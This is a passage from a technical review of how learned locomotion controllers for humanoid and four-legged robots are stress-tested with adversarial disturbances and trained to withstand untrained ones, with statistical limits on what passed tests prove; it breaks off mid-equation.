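*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025) provides the clearest comparison between random and chosen disturbances. Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained an adversary against simulated Unitree G1 humanoids that walked over rough ground or copied recorded human movements. The adversary could alter sensor readings, commands, joint torques and the settings of the position loops. The random disturbances affected the same quantities within the same limits.

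Their adversary also has to choose when to act. It pays a penalty λ for each step on which it disturbs the robot:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat r_t\right]-\lambda\sum_t b_t$$

The term r̂_t rewards instability and falls, and b_t is 1 when the adversary acts and 0 otherwise. The adversary did nothing on flat ground, then briefly disturbed the robot as it reached a flight of stairs, and the robot fell. A tester could use this timing to decide when to push a real robot.

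| Controller trained with | Success under random disturbances | Success under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| The adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A developer who tested the second controller only with random disturbances would have seen a success rate of 94.4% and missed the weakness. The 95.7% in the last row is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues do not describe training a new adversary against the finished controller, and one might find new weaknesses.

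A robot can fall in every run and still have a low reported fall rate. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which attacks two simulated four-legged robots, defines the fall rate as the number of falls divided by the number of control steps. Each run ends at the first fall, so a robot that fell after one second (100 steps) of every run would have a fall rate of 1%.

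Searches for failures in robot arms mostly change what the arm sees or handles. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, looked for small changes to an object's shape that make an arm fail. Their program bends a digital model of the object in many ways, tests each version in simulation, and makes further changes to the most harmful ones. On a real arm, the resulting shapes cut the success rate from 90% to as little as 22.5%. Retraining on a harmful shape brought the success rate on that shape back up to as much as 90%.

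*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports that optimised changes to camera images reduced the success of three learned controllers for surgical arms by 63% to 67% on average.

Searching can also show whether a repair worked. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated eye-surgery robot whose controller was not learned. Three numbers describe the starting position of its needle. An evolutionary search that concentrated on failure-prone positions detected the drop in failures after a software fix. Although the position has only three numbers, covering every cell of a grid did not reveal all the ways the robot could fail, because its behaviour varied within a cell.

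A controller's own predictions can sometimes narrow the search, which saves simulation time. *OneSteer* (2026) presents a humanoid controller that plans its next movements from random starting noise. When its plans for the same movement differ widely, the robot is more likely to fail at that movement. The controller failed on 90% of the movements whose plans differed most, which were the top 2% of 7,884 recorded movements. Ranking the movements by how much their plans differed was more than ten times faster than simulating each one five times. This method identifies difficult movements and has not been shown to work for pushes or loads.

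### Searching within a chosen space

The main objection to all these methods is that a person decides what the adversary may change. Shi and colleagues let theirs alter commands, orientation estimates and forces, so it could never discover a fall caused by a jammed knee. They also left out errors in the 208 height measurements that the stronger controller uses to sense the ground, and they acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. According to this objection, the search finds only new sequences of disturbances that people had already thought of, which are still "known unknowns" in Dietterich's sense.

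The objection is correct about types of disturbance, but designers also often fail to foresee how disturbances combine and when they occur. The engineers who built the Subterranean Challenge controller knew about sensor errors, awkward commands and slipping feet, but they could hardly have listed in advance the sequence of small errors that topples the robot.

In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) chose 64 parameters to describe a terrain and searched for values that made a simulated Cassie robot fail in different ways. They ran each terrain 20 times from slightly different starting states and favoured terrains on which the robot failed consistently. The search produced 930 terrains. One of them revealed a fault the researchers had not expected, in which the robot always turned to the same side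 on a narrow platform, but only if the platform had a particular width.

Engineers at ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, have had similar experiences with a search that places obstacles in a robot's path. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), all eight participants rated the search effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures. The company keeps the performance data confidential, so this evidence is opinion rather than a count of failures. Some participants worried that real obstacles are less regular than the simulated boxes and cylinders.

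Some researchers try to avoid listing the variations at all. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to map images and descriptions of a robot arm's successes and failures so that similar outcomes lie close together. A second program searches the map for areas where failure is likely, including conditions nobody has tried. RoboMD found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than methods that ask a vision-language model. However, the researchers built the map from variations they already suspected of causing trouble, and the search program infers each outcome from the nearest known example. The map can suggest a new colour or lighting condition to test, but it provides little evidence about a disturbance unlike any of the examples.

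## Which training methods help against untrained disturbances

Retraining against an adversary fixes the weaknesses that a search has found, but the search can't include disturbances that nobody has thought of. Several training methods are meant to help with those also. Some add a disturbance to the simulation that is general enough to stand in for many others, and some give the controller a way to detect what is acting on it. Published tests of these methods vary in how much the disturbances differ from those used in training, so each result below is labelled by whether the disturbances were larger, differently timed, combined or new in type.

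### Wider domain randomisation

The simplest method is to widen the ranges from which the simulator draws masses, friction and motor settings. This can help with an untrained disturbance that moves the robot in a similar way to a trained one. For example, a heavier trunk and a weak knee motor both make the knee sag, so training with heavy trunks partly prepares the controller for a weak motor.

Training on more slippery floors makes a robot more cautious if it can't tell how slippery the current floor is, because it has to brake gently enough for the most slippery floor it might be on. If the lowest friction coefficient in training falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the hardest safe braking falls from 7.8 to 3.9 m/s², and the robot needs twice the distance to stop, even on a floor with good grip.

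*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* measured this drawback on a simulated TOCABI, a humanoid 1.80 m tall weighing about 100 kg. The researchers trained controllers with narrow, medium and wide ranges, then tested how well they followed speed commands in a second simulator with ordinary settings. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with the medium ones and 0.27 m/s with the wide ones. The narrow ranges probably did worst because the second simulator differed slightly from the first. Going from medium to wide increased the error by about a third. The paper does not report how the three versions handled untrained disturbances, so we can't tell whether the extra caution from wider ranges helped against them.

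Training with random disturbances can also produce a gait that wastes energy. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, applied random forces and torques to the trunk of a simulated ANYmal C at every time step. When the forces could exceed 5 N, about 1% of the robot's weight, and the torques 3 N·m, the robot learned to pronk (jump with all four feet at once) instead of walking normally. Pronking withstood disturbances to the trunk well, but it used too much energy and was unsuitable for the real robot.

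### Random torques at the joints

Campanaro and colleagues therefore moved the random disturbance from the trunk to the joints. Their method, ERFI (extended random force injection), adds up to two random torques to the output of the position loop:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{ref}}-q) - K_d\,\dot q + \tau^{\text{r}} + \tau^{\text{o}}$$

The simulator draws a new torque τʳ at every update of the loop, but draws the offset τᵒ only once, at the start of each episode. In the version that worked best, half of the simulated robots received only τʳ and the other half only τᵒ.

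The torque offset can imitate many physical changes. On ANYmal C, K_p is 80 N·m per radian, so an offset of 20 N·m shifts the angle at which a joint settles by 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees. An unexpected load or a badly calibrated joint sensor would have much the same effect. The changing torque also makes a joint reach its target sooner or later than expected, which imitates delays and friction.

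Campanaro and colleagues tested simulated robots climbing 50 random staircases. They changed one thing at a time, including the trunk's mass (from 22 to 65 kg, compared with 27 kg in training), the friction, the strength of gravity and a force on the trunk of up to 150 N for three seconds. All of these had stayed fixed during ERFI's training, so each change was a new type of disturbance. They then repeated the tests with an arm mounted on the robot's back, which added a second untrained change to each test.

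Training with only the changing torque gave the worst results. Controllers trained with the offset, alone or in the half-and-half mixture, had success rates 53% higher on average when the trunk's mass varied and about 62% higher with the arm mounted. This fits the calculation for actuator noise, in which fast random errors largely cancelled. The offset-trained controllers often performed similarly to one trained with extensive domain randomisation and a learned model of the motors, and sometimes better. A real ANYmal C walked with the arm on its back, and a real Unitree A1 withstood kicks, but the paper gives no trial counts.

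### Random torques that depend on the robot's movement

A constant offset can't reproduce every disturbance. If a cable pulls on a knee like a spring, for example, the extra torque grows as the knee bends. Neither ERFI nor a different value for the leg's mass can reproduce this dependence on the joint's angle.

The TOCABI researchers start from the observation that changing any setting in a simulator affects the joints exactly as an added torque would, and that this torque depends on the robot's state s. Domain randomisation can produce only the torque patterns that the simulator's own formulas allow. Their method generates the torque with a small neural network instead:

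$$\tau_\phi(s) = \sigma\tanh\big(\text{network}_\phi(s)\big)$$

The program draws new random weights φ for each episode and never trains them, so every episode has a different, arbitrary rule for computing extra torque from posture and motion. The limit σ is 50 N·m for joint torques, and the program also pushes the trunk with up to 80 N. The program leaves half of the simulated robots undisturbed, because otherwise the controller does not learn a proper gait.

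The researchers compared this method with domain randomisation and a version of ERFI. They commanded simulated robots to walk at 0.8 m/s and recorded the average speed:

| Condition | Domain randomisation | ERFI version | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Highest joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Untrained springs in the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

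The first controller coped worst with high joint damping, although it was the only one that had trained with varied damping. High damping was a new type of disturbance for the other two, as were the springs for all three. The springs were also stiff, at 250 N·m per radian, so a joint that moved more than 0.2 radians from its starting angle met a larger torque than any in training.

The domain randomisation baseline looks weak, since it reached only about half the commanded speed before any disturbance. Part of the gap in the table may therefore reflect differences in how well the controllers walked when undisturbed. However, the paper elsewhere gives the baseline a typical speed error of 0.20 m/s, apparently for the same command, which is inconsistent with an average shortfall of 0.38 m/s.

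Another simulated test combined soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet for 60 seconds. It used three controllers per method, each trained from a different random seed. All three trained with domain randomisation fell within six seconds. Two of the three ERFI controllers fell, one after 12 seconds and the other after 52. None of the three trained with state-dependent torques fell, though they averaged only 0.47 m/s.

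The researchers then gave the real TOCABI feet that were 3 kg heavier and gripped the floor differently, added batteries of about 3 kg each to its body, and had it walk across a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. This was a combined test, and the soft mat was new in type. They again report three training seeds per method:

| Training | Ordinary laboratory floor | Changed feet, added batteries and soft mat |
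|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Walked, with similar accuracy | All three seeds fell |
| ERFI version | Walked, with similar accuracy | Some seeds finished, others fell or veered badly |
| State-dependent torques | Walked, with similar accuracy | All three seeds finished |

This is some of the best evidence that a training method carries over to untrained conditions, because it comes from a real robot and the training was repeated, though with only three seeds per method. If the first and last methods were equally good and three of their six controllers fell, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three were trained with domain randomisation.

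The comparison may also understate how well ERFI works. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* appears to have replaced ERFI's constant offset with a random change of up to 20% in motor strength. Campanaro and colleagues had found that the offset produced most of ERFI's benefit.

### Adversarial and H-infinity training

In adversarial training, the controller and the adversary learn together. Keeping them balanced is difficult because the controller can't learn anything if the adversary is too strong early on.

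H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, deals with this by charging the adversary for the force it uses. Let z be the error, such as the distance of the trunk from where it should be, and d the disturbance. The designer looks for a controller u such that

$$\min_u\;\max_d\int_0^\infty\left(\|z\|^2-\eta^2\|d\|^2\right)dt<0$$

If the worst disturbance can't make this integral positive, the total squared error never exceeds η² times the total squared disturbance. So η bounds the error per unit of disturbance, and a smaller η means a more robust robot.

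The bound also guarantees stability against any unmodelled effect that turns errors into forces at a rate below 1/η. For example, if η is 0.001 metres per newton and the robot catches on a cable that pulls back with less than 1,000 N per metre of displacement, it stays stable, whichever way the cable pulls and however the force varies with time. This guarantee gives a stronger reason to expect robustness to untrained disturbances than practice with random forces can, but the proof requires a known model of the robot.

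In 2024, Long, Yu and colleagues, in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, adapted the idea to a learned controller. Their cost C is the gap between the task reward the robot earns and the highest possible one. The adversary applies a force to the robot's centre of mass and tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(C_t-\eta\,\|d_t\|\right)\right]$$

The controller maximises its usual reward under a constraint that keeps the average cost below η times the average force.

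This constraint is weaker than the classical bound. After each round, the training program moves η towards the robot's latest ratio of cost to force instead of fixing η in advance, so η partly reflects how well the controller is doing. The constraint also holds only for forces that this adversary has learned to apply. A jammed knee involves no outside force, so d is zero and the bound puts no useful limit on the damage.

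Long and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated Unitree Aliengo, a four-legged robot, using forces of up to 100 N. Under random forces within that range, it did about as well as a controller trained on random forces, and better on stairs. They then applied 150 N for half a second every four seconds, which was stronger than the training forces and timed differently. Their controller followed the commanded speed best on slopes, stairs and uneven ground. It also did best when they trained a new adversary against each finished controller, which tests new sequences of familiar forces. The paper shows all these results as curves.

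When the researchers removed the constraint on cost per unit of force but kept the adversary, the robot hardly moved forward. Adding an adversary without this or a similar constraint can produce a worse controller than training with random pushes.

In a harder task, a Unitree A1 had to balance on its hind legs. Training allowed forces of up to 50 N, and the test applied 100 to 150 N for 0.2 seconds. The H-infinity controller generally fell less often than one trained with random forces. The exception was a vertical force of 140 N, which is more than the robot's weight of about 118 N and may have lifted it off the floor. The adversary that chose the H-infinity controller's training forces never used more than 30 N, so training with well-chosen weak forces worked better here than training with random forces that could be stronger.

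Long and colleagues showed real robots recovering from kicks, pulls on the legs and a collision with a 3 kg object, but did not count successes. All their scored tests used outside forces, so the results do not show whether the training helps with a new type of disturbance. Tessler and colleagues provide better evidence from simulations, in which practice with harmful commands also helped when body masses changed. However, Glossop found no general advantage for adversarial training.

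### Adapting from recent history

A controller can be less cautious if it can work out which of the robots in the training range it has. In Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), published in 2021, the controller receives a short list of numbers z that summarises the robot's physical condition. During training, an encoder network computes z from facts that only the simulator knows, such as the true load and friction. A second network learns to reconstruct z from recent sensor readings and commands:

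$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat z-z\|^2\right]$$

On the real robot, the reconstruction ẑ replaces z. The four-legged robot that carried a load in 2020, a type of disturbance absent from its training, had learned in a related way. Its training used a teacher that had access to the simulator's hidden values and a student that did not.

This kind of adaptation can carry over to untrained disturbances because z describes how the robot responds and need not identify the cause. An untrained fault that makes one side sag may produce the same z as an off-centre load, and the response learned for the load may also work for the fault. But the second network has only learned to estimate conditions from training. If a knee jams, it will still output some combination of mass, friction and motor strength, and the controller will act on it. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) argues that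 such networks struggle to recover the underlying physics when the disturbance is severe.

The delay also matters. In Yang and colleagues' test, the trunk's mass suddenly doubled, a change that was larger than those in training and timed differently. RMA did well, but the robot's speed dropped most just after the change.

*PACE* tested two history-based controllers for the Lite3 and found the same trade-off. With a constant 11 kg load, HIMLOCO, which infers conditions from how the robot responds to its own commands, had a speed error of 0.25 m/s, compared with 0.48 m/s for a standard teacher-student controller. But after a sideways push of 80 N lasting 0.48 seconds, HIMLOCO took 0.30 seconds to recover and the standard controller took 0.20. The paper reports one such push for each controller, so which controller recovers faster might change with more pushes.

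### Disturbance observers

A disturbance observer computes the unknown force from the laws of mechanics instead of learning to recognise it. For the joints of a legged robot, those laws are

$$M\ddot q + C\dot q + G - J^{\top}F_c = \tau + \tau_d$$

The left side contains the joints' inertia, the effects of their speed, gravity, and the forces on the feet. On the right, τ is the motor torque and τ_d is any other torque needed to explain the motion. An added load, a push and a weak motor all contribute to τ_d.

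Solving for τ_d directly requires the joint accelerations q̈, which the robot can obtain only by differencing noisy speed readings. PACE's developers tried this, and the real robot quickly fell. An observer avoids the problem by keeping an extra variable ζ:

$$\hat\tau_d = \zeta + LM\dot q,\qquad \dot\zeta = L\left(C\dot q + G - J^{\top}F_c - \tau - \hat\tau_d\right)$$

If M is constant, differentiating the first equation and substituting the second shows that the estimate moves towards τ_d at a rate proportional to its error, as in CARO, but without the need to measure or compute acceleration. If the disturbance changes by at most D each second, the error eventually settles below D/L.

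Disturbance observers have the clearest reason to carry over to a new type of disturbance, because their equations don't assume a particular type. An observer can detect that a dead motor is producing no torque, but commanding more torque from that motor will not help. A torque correction also can't replace a step when a push has moved the capture point beyond the foot. And if a neural network takes the observer's estimate as input, any estimate that did not arise in training is new to that network.

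#### ADAPT

*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the observer's estimate to the controller of a Unitree G1 as an extra input. Training starts without disturbances, then applies gradually increasing forces to the torso and the ends of the limbs. The baseline has the same network and training but does not receive the estimate, so the comparison is a fair test of what the observer adds.

In simulation, Lyu and colleagues pulled the robot's torso with constant forces of up to 60 N, compared with a maximum of 40 N in training. The test differed from training only in the size of the force. With the estimate, the robot kept closer to its commanded speed and drifted and turned less, especially under the stronger forces.

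They also hung weights of 1, 2 and 4 kg from the real robot's right hand and ran three trials per controller for each combination of weight and speed. The baseline leaned towards the load and drifted further to one side as the weight increased. The controller with the observer leaned away from the load and walked straighter.

Lyu and colleagues describe the 4 kg load as outside the training distribution, but it is unclear how much it differed from the training forces. It weighs 39 N, and they state that training included forces on the "end-effectors", which normally means the hands. If those forces also reached 40 N, the main difference was that a real weight has inertia.

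The estimate responds too slowly to help against kicks. The observer's gain is 3 per second, and its output passes through a filter that blocks fluctuations faster than about once a second. As a result, the estimate reflects only about 1.5% of a sudden change after 0.1 seconds and half of it after 0.5 seconds. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the delay and suggest separating fast disturbances from slow ones in future work. They measured speed error and drift in simulation but did not report falls, so their results don't show how much more force the robot could survive.

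#### PACE

PACE subtracts the estimate from the motor torque, which cancels part of the disturbance directly, and also passes the estimate to the network. The observer runs throughout training, so the network learns to walk with the correction in place.

PACE reduced the average speed error across eleven simulated conditions by 57.0% compared with the standard teacher-student controller and by 18.1% compared with HIMLOCO. All eleven conditions used types of disturbance that were present in training, and only five exceeded the training range. Three of those five were loads of 5 to 11 kg, compared with at most 3 kg in training, and two moved the centre of mass 2 cm forwards, compared with at most 1 cm. Two other conditions, one moving the centre of mass 3 cm sideways and one weakening all the motors to 80% of normal, were exactly at the edge of the training range. The remaining four weakened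 only some of the motors to 80%, which was at most a new combination of motor strengths.

The tests on the real Lite3 went further. The researchers had trained every controller on flat ground, then sent the robot off ledges of increasing height, five times for each height. A ledge was new in type:

| Controller | 8 cm | 10 cm | 12 cm | 14 cm | 16 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard teacher-student | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
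| With torque correction only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| PACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PACE also walked without falling in all five trials on each of four outdoor surfaces: flagstones, grass, sand and gravel. The standard controller did so in three trials on flagstones, two on gravel and none on grass or sand. On large rocks, PACE succeeded in three of five trials and the version with only torque correction succeeded in four.

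In a test of larger loads, the standard controller carried up to 7.5 kg, the version with torque correction 11 kg, and PACE 11.5 kg, almost the robot's own weight. Most of the gain came from correcting the torque. Also giving the estimate to the network mattered more on the high ledges.

The push test shows that an observer can help without estimating the push accurately. PACE recovered 0.07 seconds after the 80 N push ended, compared with 0.14 seconds for torque correction only. But the observer's gain L is 1 per second, so by the end of the push its estimate had covered only about 38% of the change. When the robot recovered, the estimate had hardly begun to fall, and the correction was still opposing a push that had ended. The speed of the recovery must therefore have come largely from the trained network and the position loops. It is also unclear whether the controller had been trained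 on pushes. *PACE* does not list them among its randomised quantities, but the simulator supplied the network's encoder with external forces during training.

### How new the tests were

The methods above finish training before the test begins, so they can be compared by how far the tests departed from that training:

| Method | Novelty tested | Example of the most novel test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Combined, new in type | Real humanoid with changed body on a soft mat (fell) |
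| ERFI | Combined, new in type | Untrained arm on a real ANYmal C |
| State-dependent torques | Combined, new in type | Real humanoid with changed body on a soft mat (walked) |
| H-infinity training | Larger, differently timed | Simulated 150 N pushes |
| Adapting from history | Larger, differently timed, new in type | Untrained load on a real four-legged robot |
| ADAPT | Larger | Simulated pulls of 60 N |
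| PACE | Larger, new in type | Real 16 cm ledges after training on flat ground |

ADAPT is the only method here that was clearly tested on disturbances that differed from training only in size. H-infinity training has scored results for larger and differently timed forces, but not for new types of disturbance. None of the studies of ADAPT, H-infinity training, ERFI, state-dependent torques or PACE tested a jammed joint or a load that suddenly drops off. They also didn't train another controller on the held-out disturbance for comparison, so nobody can calculate what share of the possible gain carried over.

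### Learning after deployment

A robot can also keep learning after it meets a new disturbance. When Fey and colleagues' Mini Cheetah carried sloshing water, a type of disturbance it had not been trained for, it adjusted only its speed command.

Dai and colleagues retrain the walking controller itself. They first train it in simulation, together with a network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. They then run the real robot under the new conditions and record how it moves. After correcting the network with these recordings, they retrain the controller on the network's predictions instead of in the simulator, without using the real robot again.

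The recordings have to cover the movements the controller might make during retraining. Data from a single controller covers only a narrow set of movements, and outside that set the prediction network may return plausible but wrong results. Dai and colleagues therefore collect data with several versions of the controller, including earlier ones and some with added noise, and keep the retrained controller close to the original.

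They report "competitive adaptability" on a real two-legged robot carrying up to 80% of its own weight, and on a floor covered in oil. Both are familiar kinds of change, new mainly in how extreme they are.

These tests measure something different from the others in this section, because the retrained controller, like Digit's, has already practised on data from the load used to test it. The method also needs a lasting disturbance, since a kick is over before the robot can collect any data. The original controller has to keep the robot upright while it records the data, so a tester should count falls during data collection as well as after retraining. A further test would be to remove the load after retraining and check whether the controller, having adapted to the weight, can still cope without it.

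## What passed tests can establish

PACE walked off the 16 cm ledge in all five of its trials. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows only that its true success rate is at least 55%, because a controller that succeeds 55% of the time would also pass five trials in a row about one time in twenty.

### How much a clean record proves

If a controller succeeds with probability p in each trial, and no trial affects the next, it passes n trials in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest success rate that is still compatible with the record:

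$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a controller passes all n trials, and n is more than about 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. A single failure raises that limit noticeably. At the same confidence level, ten successes in ten trials support a success rate of at least 74%, while nine in ten support a rate of at least 61%.

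A test that covers many conditions can look stronger than it is. Suppose a robot passes five trials, the number van Marum and colleagues planned for each setting, in each of 20 combinations of force and direction. With no failures in 100 trials, the upper bound on the average failure rate over that mix is 3%, but the bound for any single combination is still 45%. A robot that fell 40% of the time in one combination and never in the others would have an 8% chance of passing all 100 trials.

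Whether a failure rate of 0.3% is acceptable depends on how often something disturbs the robot. If people bump into it once a day, it falls about once a year, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots has about three falls a day.

These limits also hold only for disturbances drawn the same way as in the test. Shi and colleagues' simulated ANYmal survived 1,000 random trials but fell in every trial against their adversary.

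### From tested types to untested ones

Let B be the share of disturbances in service that belong to types the test left out. The overall failure rate is then

$$F=(1-B)\,F_{\text{tested}}+B\,F_{\text{untested}}$$

More trials narrow the estimate of a controller's failure rate on the disturbances tested, but they provide no information about its failure rate on untested disturbances, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the controller fails on at most 0.3% of tested disturbances, and 5% of the disturbances it meets in use are untested, its overall failure rate could be as high as 5.3%. A million more trials with the same pushes and no failures would lower that limit only to 5.0%.

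An engineer can argue from mechanics that F_untested is low, for example because losing a payload moves the trunk in much the same way as a push. Testing the controller on a held-out disturbance can support this argument, but only for that type of disturbance. Because counting successes on the tested types cannot support it, several researchers have tried to estimate B or to describe more precisely what a test covers.

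### Estimating how much is still unseen

I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate B while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Suppose a warehouse logs 200 disturbances to its robots and sorts them by type, and eight types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next disturbance will be of a new type is

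$$\hat B=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{8}{200}=4\%$$

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of entries. To see why, remove one entry from the log and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199. It would have been new only if its type appears nowhere else, which is true of eight entries in 200.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose using this idea to check a machine learning system before deployment. They also count types that appear in the data but too rarely, for example fewer than five times. They tried it on recordings from wearable motion sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, but not on robots. One set of recordings contained 14 types when they sorted it by activity alone, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. The under-represented share rose with each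 division, and with a still finer one it reached about 95%. (They computed these shares directly from the counts, without the Good–Turing correction for types that never appeared.)

The estimated share of unseen kick types depends on how the tester sorts the kicks. If a tester logs 200 kicks simply as "kick", no type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. If the tester sorts them by eight directions, five heights, four moments in the stride and five strengths, there are 800 possible types. If all 800 are equally likely, about 156 of the 200 kicks will be the only one of their type, so the estimate is 78%. A useful division would group kicks that the controller handles alike, but the tester doesn't know those groups before testing.

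The method also assumes that the entries are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Laboratory kicks don't meet this assumption, because researchers choose them. A log of disturbances recorded in service comes closer, but one careless worker may bump the robot in the same way twenty times, and moving the robot to another building changes the distribution.

Even with independent draws, 200 entries are too few to estimate precisely the missing mass, which is the total probability of the types not yet seen. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the expected squared error can be as large as about 0.61/n, which for 200 entries means a typical error of 5.5 percentage points. The estimate also doesn't identify the missing types or measure how hard they are to survive.

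### Koopman's argument about rare surprises

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, doubts that developers can ever collect enough unusual cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he compares training data to a sample of a million lottery tickets, which almost certainly leaves out the jackpot. There are so many kinds of rare events on the road that their combined risk is too large to ignore. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should drive on after stopping at a stop sign on a fixed post, but it should stay stopped if a construction worker is holding the sign.

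*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make an autonomous vehicle safe enough. Two hypothetical vehicles show why. The first faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 1,000 hours, and the second faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a million hours. Both meet a surprise every 100 hours on average. After engineers fix ten kinds for each vehicle, the first has none left, while the second still has 99.9% of them. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events and the large number of variables needed to describe a driving environment.

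Koopman also warns that retraining on a newly discovered case sometimes fails to fix it. However, he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in training and concludes that every mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect must involve one, so no mistake could count as evidence against his account.

His argument assumes that most surprises need their own fix, which is less true of kicks than of traffic. A controller doesn't have to interpret a kick, because whatever the cause, the immediate effect is a change in the trunk's linear and angular velocity, which six numbers can describe. Practice with some kicks should therefore help with many others, but the ANYmal controller that had practised diagonal pushes was still weak against purely sideways ones. The conditions around a kick vary much more. A robot may be carrying a loose load on a wet ramp with a worn knee when someone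 kicks it, and no developer can train on every such combination.

Koopman's remedy is also much harder to apply to robots. He recommends that vehicles request help from remote human assistants in unfamiliar situations, but notes that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening. A humanoid that has just been kicked may have less than half a second to put its foot in the right place.

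### Sampling a whole region of conditions

Because a single failure rate does not show which conditions a robot handles poorly, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, looked for the region of conditions in which a simulated robot rarely falls. In their push test, the region was defined by walking speed, forward or backward force, and sideways force. They divided it into a grid in steps of 0.2 m/s and 5 N, and pushed the robot's torso every two seconds.

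Their program starts runs from random points on the grid. When the robot falls, the program removes the points that led to the fall and tests more points nearby. It stops after N runs in a row have stayed inside the remaining region without a fall, where

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Here ε is the largest failure probability the tester will accept, and 1 − β is the confidence level. For an ε of 2% and 99.9% confidence, N is 342. In three other tests of a learned controller for Digit, the whole search took 619 runs on average, and each run lasted at most ten seconds.

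The method found weaknesses that a test at one setting would have missed. One learned controller for Cassie was more stable against pushes from the left when walking at 0.2 m/s, and against pushes from the right at 0.4 m/s. Without pushes, the robot drifted slightly to the left at the lower speed and to the right at the higher one, which may explain the difference. With another controller, Cassie followed slow changes in commanded speed and hardly reacted to very fast ones, but fell when the speed changed at intermediate rates.

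Weng and colleagues assume that every factor outside the grid, such as friction and the stepping phase, follows an unknown but fixed distribution set by the test. A kick to the hip or a half-second pull would violate this assumption if the test had included only short pushes to the torso. Testers could add height and duration as dimensions, but with ten values per dimension, the grid grows from 1,000 points in three dimensions to 100 million in eight.

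The permitted failures can also be concentrated in a small part of the region. If the region consists of 100 equally likely pushes, a robot could fall every time it receives either of two particular pushes and still meet the 2% limit.

The stated confidence also applies only to a single region tested once. After each fall, the program changes the region and starts counting again, so the search has several chances to accept an unsafe region by luck. On average, 116 of the 619 runs failed. If each new count carried a 0.1% chance of a lucky pass, the combined chance could reach about 12%. It is probably much lower, because the regions tested early in the search contain many failures and are very unlikely to pass.

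Most runs in random sampling also test easy cases. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* notes that tests based on normal operation may produce too few failures to estimate their probability. Testers can sample harsh disturbances more often and weight the results by how common each disturbance is in service. But Weng and colleagues point out that those frequencies are hard to justify, and for kicks to walking robots a tester would mostly have to guess them.

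### Certifying a safety margin during operation

Some statistical tests stay valid however often the tester checks the results, which avoids the problem of repeated attempts. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, apply such tests to the margin of a safety filter, which plays the same role as D in the example of the wheeled robot near a platform edge. At each step, their filter requires

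$$h\big(\hat f(x_t,u_t)\big)-c\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

where f̂ is the model's prediction of the next state, c is the margin, and γ sets how fast h may fall. After the step, the program measures how far the actual h fell below the predicted one. If the shortfall is larger than c, the margin was too small for that step.

The filter starts with a large margin known to be safe and looks for evidence that a smaller one would do. For each candidate margin, it keeps an evidence score, called an e-value, which starts at 1 and changes at every step:

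$$E_{t+1}=E_t\,\big[1+\lambda(\alpha-Z_t)\big]$$

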